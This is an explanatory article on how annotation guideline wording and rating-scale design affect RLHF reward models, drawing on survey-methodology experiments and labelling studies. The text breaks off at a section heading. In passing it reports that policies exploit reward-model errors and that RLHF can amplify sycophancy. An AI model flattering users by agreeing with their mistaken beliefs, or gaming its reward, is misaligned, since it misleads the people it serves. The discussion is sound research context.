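# How rating-scale labels and annotation guidelines shape reward models

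## How a rater's instructions reach the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect these judgements and fit a second model to them, called the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. The people who judge the answers, known as annotators or raters, follow written instructions (the annotation guideline) and record their judgements on a scale whose points are labelled with words such as "slightly better" or "very helpful". Survey researchers have long known that such words affect the answers people give. Researchers have asked only more recently whether they also affect the reward that a model learns, and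 few studies have traced a change of wording through to that reward.

### The route from guideline to model

A developer writes the guideline. An annotator reads it, interprets it, and judges a response, and the judgement becomes a label. Training then fits a reward model to many such labels by minimizing a quantity called the training loss. The reward model scores new responses, and further training adjusts the language model to score well.

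The developer's own preferences influence the reward from the start. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, and answered the annotators' questions about edge cases. For this reason, they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" (quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). They also used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, labelling instructions have since become intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

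Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that labelling resembles answering a survey. They borrow a four-step account of survey response, in which people understand the question, search their memory for relevant information, combine what they recall into an answer, and match that answer to the choices offered. People take shortcuts at every step. Survey respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they believe they already know what a word means. Eckman and colleagues suspect that clearer wording would improve labels too, but they knew of no research that had tested this.

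At the far end of the route, the developer adjusts the language model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write the quantity as

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the response probabilities of the trained model π have moved from those of π_ref, the model before this step, and τ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained only to maximize the reward will learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

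### Ratings, comparisons and checklists

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another answered "Cyril Ramaphosa" and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

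A developer could have collected that judgement in other forms. With single ratings, the annotator scores each answer by itself, say 1 for Zuma and 3 for Ramaphosa on a scale from 0 to 4. With a pairwise comparison, the annotator picks a winner and perhaps says by how much it wins. With a rubric checklist, the annotator or an AI judge goes through written criteria. Suppose these ask whether the answer names the current president, whether it keeps to one sentence, and whether it warns that the information may be out of date. The Zuma answer meets one criterion and the Ramaphosa answer meets two. (Rubric scores can also serve directly as the reward in training.)

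Of these, the comparison gives the least information about the rater's reasons. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, and one label cannot show which of these qualities made the rater prefer it. The reward model has to learn that from thousands of other pairs, in which correctness, length and caution may also occur together.

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) lists RLHF projects with scales of 3 to 19 points. Some scales include a middle option for ties. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale without one, so raters had to favor one response. Lambert reports, however, that most developers reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

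### What each loss keeps

The standard loss for comparisons goes back to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(winner preferred) = σ(r_winner − r_loser), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer a reward of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82, to the Ramaphosa answer being preferred. If the annotator chose that answer, the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator chose the Zuma answer, the loss is about 1.70, and training strongly pushes the Zuma answer's reward up and the Ramaphosa answer's reward down.

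Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the difference at 1.5 and the loss at 0.20. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. All the rewards for one prompt can shift by the same amount, and that amount can vary from prompt to prompt, without changing the loss.

A regression reward model learns to predict the ratings themselves. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia trained models of both kinds, and their regression models minimise the squared error between the predicted and actual ratings. Suppose the model predicts 2.5 for the answer "Ramaphosa" and 1.5 for "Zuma", and the actual ratings are 3 and 1. Each prediction is off by half a point, so the mean squared error is 0.25. If the developer only renumbers the scale from 0–4 to 1–5, the ratings become 4 and 2, the errors become 1.5 and 0.5, and the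 loss rises to 1.25. The model must then learn to predict higher numbers for the same answers.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits this loss into two parts. One measures errors in the gaps between responses to a prompt, and the other is the squared difference between the mean reward and the mean rating for that prompt. In the example, the jump comes from the second part, which goes from 0 to 1 while the first stays at 0.25.

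The mean part can carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on rated answers, once with each prompt's correct mean rating and once with no mean term. Each model then picked the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, the one trained with correct means picked responses whose ratings averaged 0.118 points higher on the 0–4 scale. But the model without means was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, getting 76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%. The level of the ratings therefore matters to a developer who filters data across prompts, but much less when a language model trains against the reward, because adding a constant to the reward for every response to one prompt raises the average reward by the same amount whatever the language model does.

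The effect of a guideline's wording depends on which loss trains the reward model. If a phrase makes annotators score every answer to a medical question one point lower, the shift cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so a model trained on comparisons doesn't learn it. A regression model does learn it, and scores answers to medical questions lower as though they were worse.

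### Where an instruction gets in

An instruction can change what a reward model learns by determining which attributes count, where the boundaries between labels fall, and what happens to judgements that fit no label well.

Annotators can interpret the same attribute differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Consistency checks will not reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives stable answers even if the question meant something else. Guidelines can also decide which of two correct answers a rater prefers. If the Ramaphosa answer had been compared with just the words "Cyril Ramaphosa", the choice would have depended on its advice to check recent sources. A guideline that treats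 such advice as padding would favour the short answer, while one that asks for candour about uncertainty would favour the longer one. After enough such judgements, the reward model learns to score caveats higher or lower, even on unrelated prompts.

Examples in a guideline can have the same effect without anyone intending it. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks whose questions crowdworkers wrote from instructions. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one dominant word pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions the workers wrote. When the researchers collected questions for two of the benchmarks without showing examples, the pattern became much rarer. Because the workers were writing questions rather than rating, the study doesn't measure how much examples sway a judgement.

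The boundary between two labels is the point where a 3 becomes a 4, or where "slightly better" becomes "better". Annotators apply these boundaries in the mapping step of the survey account, so two of them may think the same of an answer and still choose different labels. How much this matters depends on the loss. Reducing a comparison to "chosen" and "rejected" discards every boundary except the one between winning and losing. Regression keeps them all, as do Bradley-Terry losses that use preference strength.

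The words that mark these boundaries are often called anchors. For example, one of Kagrecha and colleagues' questions to annotators used a scale on which −5 meant "Very uncomfortable", 0 "Neutral" and +5 "Very comfortable", and in survey research those words are the scale's anchors. Psychologists also speak of anchoring when a number or example that a person has just seen pulls a later judgement towards it. Eckman and colleagues use "anchoring bias" in roughly that sense, for labellers who trust a pre-filled label too much and leave its errors in place. Scale anchors and this pull can occur together but have different remedies, so it is safest to use "anchor" for the label on the scale and "anchoring effect" for the pull.

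Wang and colleagues gave annotators seven options: three strengths of preference in each direction, and "Neither response is valid". They deliberately left out a tie so that annotators would not avoid choosing. They then discarded the "neither" verdicts, averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result. This could still produce a tie. If two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to 0. Pairs that rounded to 0 made up 22% of the samples, and none were used in training.

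Filtering out near-even pairs is sensible because they are noisy. But the pairs on which annotators split may well be the ones where the guideline allows two readings, and a reward model that never trains on them learns nothing about which reading the developer wanted. Agreement statistics won't reveal this problem. In this dataset, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878 after filtering, as one would expect when disagreements are removed.

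Averaging also loses information, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same mean as two ratings of 3. Kagrecha and colleagues found in experiments that a trained method for combining five-point answers needed about 44% fewer people than simple averaging to predict the spread of opinion equally well. The method had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers.

### Random error and shared readings

Annotators make mistakes when they skim, tire, or press the wrong key, and more labels help if those mistakes favor neither answer. If people would split evenly between two answers, the observed share choosing one of them has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. If a phrase in the guideline makes every annotator 3 points more likely to choose the longer answer, that bias is hard to distinguish from noise in 100 labels. With 10,000 labels, the bias is six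 standard errors, so the reward model will fit it and the extra data will make the model more certain of a mistaken preference.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate how a tilt of that size affects the reward and the trained model. They focus on distress among raters, which they present as a hypothesis to test, but the algebra holds for any shift that annotators share. If a fraction f of the labels carries a shift δ, the observed preference moves from p to p + fδ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and a Bradley-Terry model that fits this exactly adds log(0.53/0.47), about 0.12, to the reward difference. Training the language model then multiplies the odds between the two answers by e^(0.12/τ), which is about 3.3 if τ is 0.1. For an effect of guideline wording, f could be close to 1, because every annotator works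 under the same guideline.

A 2008 simulation by Reidsma and Carletta supports this for classifiers. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, they generated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels as a careless coder might, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, and it did better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing it on labels with the same fault overstated its performance. This could happen even with kappa above 0.8, the usual threshold for good data, if the features only weakly predicted the labels. Changing the size of the dataset made no marked difference.

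Random labeling errors still shrink the differences between rewards. If annotators flip one label in five by accident, a pair in which people prefer one response nine to one appears in the data as 74 to 26. The preferred response still gets the higher reward, but the difference shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, and collecting more labels of the same quality will not restore it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar effect in trained reward models after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a public set of comparisons. Swapping a sixth of the labels halved the average reward margin for one model, and swapping a third halved it for a larger one. Rewards also correlated more strongly with response length as more labels were swapped. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no preference to learn, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean data.

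### Two expectations

One can expect wording effects to average out. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticise current practice, accept that aggregation recovers the signal when annotators share an understanding of the task, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. Comparisons also cancel an annotator's general harshness, and a better model of the labels might account for the effects that remain. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model built for graded labels kept its accuracy when the experimenters shifted the labels systematically. Random labels did more damage. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them.

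The opposing view is that the wording of the instructions becomes part of the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result of this kind for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. If annotators as a group lean towards agreement, the learned reward can come to favour it, and training then makes agreement more common whenever agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. The same argument would apply if a guideline tilted annotators towards caveats or length.

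Which expectation holds probably depends on whether the wording's effect varies with some property of the response. A phrase that raises every rating by the same amount has little effect on what the reward model learns from comparisons. But a phrase that leads raters to give credit for caveats can separate the ratings of two answers to the same prompt, and neither loss removes that difference. Rating scales can also be too coarse at the top. When good and excellent answers all receive the highest rating, the data doesn't record the difference between them.

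In these studies, researchers simulated coders, swapped labels by computer or reasoned from equations, but none of them changed a guideline. A direct test would collect annotators' judgments of the same responses under two wordings of a guideline, then train a reward model on each set of labels. The companies best placed to run this test seldom publish their instructions. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the link between data and a model's behaviour as largely unaudited.

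## What survey experiments found about the ends of a rating scale

Survey researchers have often put the same question to two randomly chosen groups, changed only the rating scale, and compared the answers. This is the first half of the test that RLHF still lacks. The results depend on details that look trivial, such as whether the lowest point on the scale is labeled 0 or −5.

### Zero or minus five

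In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Interviewers showed each person a ladder with 11 rungs, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The rungs were numbered 0 to 10 for about half the people and −5 to +5 for the rest. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, found that 34% of people who saw the 0 to 10 scale chose the middle rung or a lower one, compared with 13% of those who saw −5 to +5. The shares choosing a rung below the middle were 14% and 4%. The shares choosing the top rung were nearly the same, at 3% for 10 and 4% for +5.

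Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers changed what respondents took the bottom label to mean. Next to a 0, "not at all successful" seems to mean a lack of success. That comes close to describing someone who has had no great successes and no great failures, so a 3 or a 4 seems fair to this person. When the same label is next to a −5, it seems to mean outright failure. The person then places a mere lack of success at 0, the middle of the scale, and chooses 0 or higher. Survey researchers call a scale unipolar if it runs from none of a quality to a lot of it, and bipolar if it runs between two opposites.

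Starting a scale at −5 instead of 0 raised students' ratings of their parents as well as of themselves. In an anonymous questionnaire, half of 101 students rated themselves and the other half rated their parents. With both scales converted to 0–10, students rated their own success at 5.96 on average when the numbers started at 0 and at 7.38 when they started at −5. The average rating of parents' success rose from 7.04 to 8.13, and ratings of childhood happiness showed the same pattern. If the effect came from a dislike of giving oneself a negative score, it should have been weaker for parents, but the researchers found no sign of that.

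In a third experiment, 22 students read other people's answers. One man had rated his satisfaction with his health at the second-lowest point, which some students saw as a 1 and others as a −4. Those who saw the 1 guessed that he had visited a doctor 1.0 times in the past month, and those who saw the −4 guessed 2.2 times. Guesses about how many exams another person had failed also roughly doubled. The sample was tiny, but the students were judging other people, so they had no self-image to protect. The result is consistent with the numbers changing the meaning of the words.

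The practical advice is to match the numbers to the kind of scale. *Rating Scales* notes that if most people have had more success than failure, a scale from −5 to +5 leaves them only its upper half to choose from. In the German survey, 72% of the people who saw that scale chose +2, +3 or +4. The kind of scale also complicates comparisons between questionnaires. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, a review of questionnaires on psychological needs, found that about half of those measuring need satisfaction and support used unipolar scales and half used bipolar ones, and that it remains unclear whether the answers mean the same thing.

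### Words at every point or only at the ends

The German ladder had words only at its two ends. Putting words on the points in between makes people use the ends less. Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, randomly gave 1,207 Dutch-speaking men in Belgium one of eight agree–disagree scales. The scales had four, five, six or seven points, with words either at every point or only at the ends. To measure extreme response style, the tendency to use the end points whatever the question, the researchers asked 21 unrelated questions and computed for each person

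ERS = ln((extreme answers + 1) / (other answers + 1))

Someone who gave 7 extreme answers out of 21 would score ln(8/15), or about −0.63. Labelling every point lowered the score by about 0.44 on average, so the odds of an extreme answer fell by roughly a third. Adding a middle point also lowered the score. Weijters and colleagues attribute the effect of full labels to the words making the intermediate points stand out, so that people choose them more often.

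Labeling every point also made people more likely to agree with statements. On the five-point scales, 38.6% agreed with "I would like to try this product" when every point had a label, compared with 24.5% when only the ends did. Full labels also reduced contradictory answers. The researchers measured these by counting how often someone agreed with both or disagreed with both of two opposed statements, such as "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand".

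| Points on the scale | Contradictory answers, words at every point | Contradictory answers, words only at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.8% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 22.8% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 64.5% |
| 7 | 14.9% | 38.4% |

Part of this pattern comes from how contradictions were counted. Someone who picks the middle point can't count as agreeing or disagreeing, so the four- and six-point scales, which have no middle point, were bound to look worse. Comparisons across each row don't have this problem, and on the seven-point scale, full labels cut contradictions by more than half.

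Most comparisons also favour full labels on reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people rather than random error. Maitland (2009), in *Should I label all scale points or just the end points*, reports that Alwin found a reliability of 0.719 for fully labelled seven-point questions in US election surveys and 0.506 for those with words only at the ends. Krosnick and Fabrigar reached the same conclusion in a 1997 review and saw the largest gains among less educated people. Tourangeau and colleagues found that the colour of the shading on web scales changed people's answers, but not when every point had a label.

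Alwin's two groups contained different questions, so something other than the labels could explain the gap. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, had earlier found a similar link across 96 questions and warned that format and topic varied together. Others often cite Krosnick and Berent's 1993 experiments in support of full labels, but according to MeasuringU, a user experience research firm, only two of those experiments tried to separate the effect of the labels from that of splitting a question into two steps.

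Experiments that randomly assigned people to scales with full labels or with words only at the ends had mixed results. For *Designing Response Scales in an Applied Setting*, Davis, Wellens and DeMaio at the US Census Bureau interviewed 300 people by telephone and repeated the questions later in the call. Full labels made 7 of 10 agree–disagree questions more reliable, but only among people who had been to college. Among people with less education, full labels made 3 of 6 questions about importance less reliable, the opposite of what Krosnick and Fabrigar's review would suggest. *Response Differences and Preferences for All-Category-Defined and End-Defined Likert Formats* (Dixon, Bobo and Stevick, 1984) found no significant difference between the formats. The literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* lists two studies in which scales with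 words only at the ends were more reliable, but most of the studies it lists favour full labels.

A scale can also score high on reliability because some people always pick the end points, which makes their answers very consistent. Weijters and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 226 British people rated how much they liked various activities and separately gave the percentage chance that they would do each one in the next two weeks. Across nine activities, liking explained 47% of the variation in those chances when the five-point scale had words only at its ends, and 36% when it had words at every point. The first figure may be higher partly because a scale with bare numbers in the middle resembles a percentage scale. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain much of the gap, but they call the result preliminary.

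They recommend labeling every point on the scale to report what people think, and labeling only the ends to estimate how one variable depends on another. Someone who trains a reward model wants to do both. Labeling every point makes it more likely that the annotator and the guideline's writer mean the same thing by a 2. Labeling only the ends may preserve more of the differences a model can learn from.

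### How far apart the points seem

A regression reward model treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but people don't, and which step they see as bigger depends on the labels. Lantz (2013), in *Equidistance of Likert-Type Scales and Validation of Inferential Methods*, asked business students which of the two steps was the bigger change on a five-point agreement scale. Of the 178 who saw words only at the ends, 44% said 4 to 5 and 29% said 3 to 4. Of the 101 who saw words at every point, 28% said 4 to 5 and 54% said 3 to 4. Lantz suggests that this is because, when the words are visible, going from "neutral" to "agree" is a change of opinion, while going from "agree" to "strongly agree" is only a change of intensity.

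So neither format gives even steps, but the distortions were generally larger with full labels. A later experiment with 4,851 members of an online panel, on questions about income inequality, also found the most even spacing on scales with words only at the ends. Bipolar scales with full labels had the least even spacing. Many preference scales use this format, running from "first response much better" to "second response much better" with words at every point.

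Lantz also thinks the wide last step could explain central tendency, the habit of avoiding the end points, since the ends seem hard to reach. If so, people should avoid the ends more when only the ends have labels, but Weijters and colleagues found that they avoid them less. A label's power to attract people to a point evidently matters more than how far away the point seems.

Researchers disagree about whether uneven steps between labels do harm. In *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser advise against a set such as "very good", "good" and "poor", because "good" is much closer to "very good" than to "poor". *Selecting Response Anchors With Equal Intervals for Summated Rating Scales* gives measured distances between common labels, because many standard statistical methods assume equal steps. But *Ratings of Equal and Unequal Response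 Choice Intervals* (1980) describes three experiments, with 32 to 81 students each, that found no difference in average ratings or reliability between equal and unequal steps.

For a regression reward model, the harm would come from uneven gaps between ratings. Suppose annotators feel that going from 3 to 4 is twice as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5. The model is trained only on the numbers, so it learns that the gaps are equal. Further training then rewards a small improvement to a good answer as much as a larger improvement to a mediocre one.

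### Crowding at the top

Many survey answers fall at the favourable end of the scale. In the Census Bureau's interviews, over 63% of answers to agree–disagree questions were "strongly agree", the top category, and close to 60% of answers about importance were "very important". For questions about frequency, at most 30% of answers were in the top category, labelled "often" or "always". The questions also differed, so the labels may explain only part of this difference. Davis and colleagues report that they had trouble detecting any effect of the format because the answers varied so little.

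*Designing questionnaires* compares hospital patients' verbal ratings of care with ratings from 0 to 10. On a question about nurses with three verbal options, 80% of the answers were in the best category, but only 48% were a 10 on the numeric scale. The best verbal category therefore combined many patients who would have given an 8 or a 9 with those who would have given a 10. With four verbal options, the difference was small. On whether patients would return to the hospital, 73% chose the best category and 67% gave a 10.

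Adding points to a scale relieves the crowding only up to a limit. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* estimated where people cross from each answer to the next as their opinion grows more favourable. These crossing points should come in order, but they were out of order in up to 17% of cases with four answers, 48% with six and 63% with eleven, which suggests that people could not tell the finer steps apart. The respondents also fell into groups with different habits. *Survey says . . . let the participant decide*, a Psychonomic Society article about this kind of research, describes some people who prefer the outermost categories, some who use the two outermost at each end, and others who avoid the extremes. Annotators may well differ in the same way.

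A questionnaire can also put more of its scale points where most answers fall. The textbook chapter *Creating appropriate rating scales*, by Bolton and Brace (2022), gives a five-point scale with "important", "very important" and "extremely important" above the neutral label and only "not important" below it. Adding two more points at the bottom would restore the balance, but people might then avoid the extremes, and the scale would lose the finer distinctions it had gained at the top.

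The strength of the end labels also matters. In two experiments on online product ratings, people gave fewer extreme ratings when the midpoint had a label. The effect was weaker when the ends had emotional labels such as "hate" and "love" instead of "very poor" and "excellent". On long scales, emotional labels also made people less likely to choose the end points. Because these raters were judging products, they resemble annotators more than people who report on their own lives do.

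### Scales that describe each level

A scale can describe what each level looks like instead of using a stronger adjective. In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published a method for building such scales, intended for head nurses rating the nurses they supervised. These scales became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales, and rubrics that describe each score level work on the same principle.

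Smith and Kendall let people who knew the job write the anchors. Head nurses listed the qualities that mattered and wrote examples of high, acceptable and low performance on each. Other head nurses then matched the unlabeled examples to the qualities. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, after checking a translation by translating it back, and dropped the examples that the second group didn't reliably match to the original quality. Judges scored the remaining examples. The examples whose scores agreed closely became the anchors, each placed on the scale at its average score.

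This work improved ratings less than the scales' inventors had hoped. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the research in 1975 and found little reason to think that these scales were more reliable than simpler ones, or less prone to lenient ratings. In 1980, Landy and Farr reached a similar conclusion about rating formats in general. Raters may still benefit from verbal labels. Krosnick and colleagues cite a 1980 comparison by Dickinson and Zellinger as evidence that people are more satisfied when more points have them.

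Retranslation may be more useful to a rubric writer than the scales themselves. The writer could give annotators the description of each level without its score and ask them to put the descriptions in order. If annotators often swap the descriptions of a 3 and a 4, their ratings will not separate those levels either.

### What to expect from preference labels

None of these experiments trained a model, so their evidence stops at the label. They do support some specific predictions.

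If the top of a helpfulness scale changes from "very helpful" to "could not be improved", fewer responses should receive the top score. Wording can change how people interpret a label even when its position stays the same. In a randomised study, *The role of response domain and scale label in the quantitative interpretation*, people gave "occasionally" a higher numerical value than "only occasionally" in the same position on the scale. Replacing a label with a near-synonym may still have no effect. Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner (2013), in *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels*, argued that people choose a label more often when its wording is familiar from everyday speech, but a 2021 replication attempt failed.

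Suppose 60% of responses get a 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and half of these drop to a 3 under the stronger label. The average falls by 0.3 points. Responses in that top group all had the same score before the change, but now about half of the pairs among them have different scores, which a regression reward model can learn from. These differences are useful only if the better responses kept their 4. If instead some annotators avoid superlatives and others don't, the differences reflect which annotator rated each response.

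When raters compare two responses directly, replacing the label "much better" with "overwhelmingly better" should move some ratings down to "better" without changing which response wins. A developer who keeps only the "chosen" and "rejected" labels would see no difference in the data.

Removing the label from the midpoint of a rating scale should produce more extreme ratings, as it did when people rated products. Removing the midpoint itself should have the same effect, and it also forces annotators to choose between responses that look equal to them. If they choose at random, their choices split evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model correctly learns a reward difference near zero. However, they may well use a tie-breaker. If 70% of them choose the longer response in such pairs, the model learns a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between responses that the annotators considered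 equally good.

In the Belgian survey, people who contradicted themselves did so far more often by disagreeing with both statements than by agreeing with both, so people without a middle option seem to lean towards the negative. This suggests that annotators rating single responses without a middle option would place lukewarm ones below the middle of the scale. The result doesn't suggest which way comparisons would shift, because neither side of a comparison scale is negative. Instead, annotators without a middle option should be less consistent, changing their verdict more often when the two responses swap places.

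If a seven-point scale from "not helpful" to "extremely helpful" is renumbered from 1–7 to −3 to +3, annotators may take −3 to mean harmful or misleading. Responses that are useless but harmless should then get higher ratings. The German averages rose from 6.4 to 7.3 on an 11-point scale, and a proportional shift on seven points would be about half a point. Low ratings would probably shift most, as they did in Germany. If weak responses rise from 2 to the equivalent of 3 while good ones stay at 6, the gap that a regression model learns shrinks from 4 to 3. Comparisons computed from these ratings would keep the same winners, apart from new ties.

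In a direct comparison, the new numbers should do little harm and may help, because "first response better" and "second response better" are already opposites. Maitland cites a meta-analysis by Saris and Gallhofer in which answers were more reliable when words and numbers matched. Labelling every point could also weaken the effect of the numbers, as it did the effect of colour, but there is little evidence on this. *Changing the Scale* varied the words and found that bipolar and unipolar labels led to different answers when every point had a label, but not when only the ends did.

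Reversing the scale should matter less than any of these changes. For *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025) gave 3,007 people in the Netherlands scales that started at either the positive or the negative end. On a range from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.567 when the positive end came first and 0.551 when it came last. The share of extreme answers was 18% either way. The small shift may come from people anchoring on the first option on the screen.

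It is unclear how well these predictions apply to annotation. Most survey respondents report on themselves from memory, and nobody can check their answers. An annotator has the text on the screen and a guideline that may define every score, so the numbers are less likely to affect how the annotator interprets the scale. The effect of a negative number doesn't depend on vanity, since it also appeared when students rated their parents or read a stranger's answers. But those students had no guideline and no practice with the scale.

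The reliability figures transfer least well to reward models. Surveys are designed to measure differences between people, so a scale counts as reliable if it separates respondents consistently. A reward model has to learn differences between responses, and lasting differences between annotators interfere with that. A scale could score as highly reliable because each annotator is consistently harsh or generous.

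A habit such as avoiding the end points also matters more in annotation than in a survey, because one annotator may rate thousands of responses, while a survey respondent fills in one questionnaire among a thousand. If most of those responses answer medical questions, a regression reward model will underrate good medical answers, just as it would if the guideline told annotators to rate them harshly.

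## Two experiments that changed the annotation task and retrained the classifier

In 1941 a researcher named Rugg published a comparison of two questions about free speech. One asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and 75% of respondents said it should not. The other asked whether it should forbid them, and only 54% said it should. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the two figures should have matched. According to *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook page, Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

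Later work suggests that the gap comes from people who don't mind much either way. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* describes four experiments with 1,008 German adults, in which indifferent respondents tended to say no to both questions. About a fifth of Rugg's respondents would have to answer this way to explain the gap. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes that people with similar attitudes translate them into different answers depending on the verb. Annotators also translate opinions into labels, so "Should we allow this response?" and "Should we block it?" may get different verdicts on borderline responses.

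Two experiments from 2023 went further than the surveys. The researchers changed the annotation task, collected labels for the same items under each version, and trained a separate classifier on each set of labels. (A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as hate speech or not.)

### Reporting a feature or judging a violation

A developer who wants a model to detect rule violations can ask annotators for facts alone and have a program apply the rule. For a rule against obscene comments, annotators would report only whether a comment contains obscene language. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method gives the same result as asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rule.

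The researchers wrote four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a pet code for an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule named three features, any one of which counted as a violation. For example, a meal broke the rule if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule, and 20 crowdworkers judged every item under each version of the task.

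Some workers said whether each feature was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if any answer was "yes". Other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

The factual answers implied more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. People who had read the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. The gap was often larger for items whose factual labels showed disagreement. The two groups differed significantly on 38% of all meals, but on 63% of the meals where that disagreement was substantial.

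Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. One was that the workers who reported facts lacked context, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin at the office may not seem to do so at a party. A third group therefore reported the same features after reading what the judgement was for, such as whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", and their answers still differed from the direct verdicts. In a smaller check, it made no significant difference whether workers judged "compliance" or "violation", which counts against an explanation like the one for "forbid" and "allow". Another small check found no significant difference between giving the verdict before the features and giving it after.

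The explanation that Balagopalan and colleagues favour is that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Describing a meal wrongly does little harm, but wrongly finding a violation may hurt someone. Suppose a false accusation seems c times as bad as a missed violation. An annotator who wants to keep the expected harm low should then report a violation only if its probability is above

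c / (1 + c)

If wrongly saying yes and wrongly saying no seem equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and someone who is 60% sure that a meal is high in sugar says yes. If wrongly saying yes seems twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67% and the same person says no. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't measure how bad each error seemed to the workers.

Counting any single "yes" as a violation can enlarge the gap. Suppose all three features of a meal are doubtful and 20% of annotators report each one. If their answers are independent, 49% of annotators report at least one feature. If reading the rule lowers each figure to 15%, only 39% do, so a drop of five points per feature becomes a drop of ten points in violations.

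The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgments of new items. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate. They also flagged more items that people had judged acceptable, as one would expect from training data that contained more violations.

Training on factual labels instead of direct verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20 to 40% of the verdicts, or discarding 50 to 95% of them. For forum comments, replacing the factual labels with verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger language model improved it by 2.1%, although results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

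These comparisons use people's verdicts as the correct answers. That makes sense if the classifier is meant to reproduce them, but a school that only wants to know which meals are sugary should prefer the factual labels. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to start with a verdict. They also chose items that arguably had at least one of the listed features, so their data probably contained more borderline cases, and a larger gap between factual labels and verdicts, than a random sample would.

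### Five layouts for the same definitions

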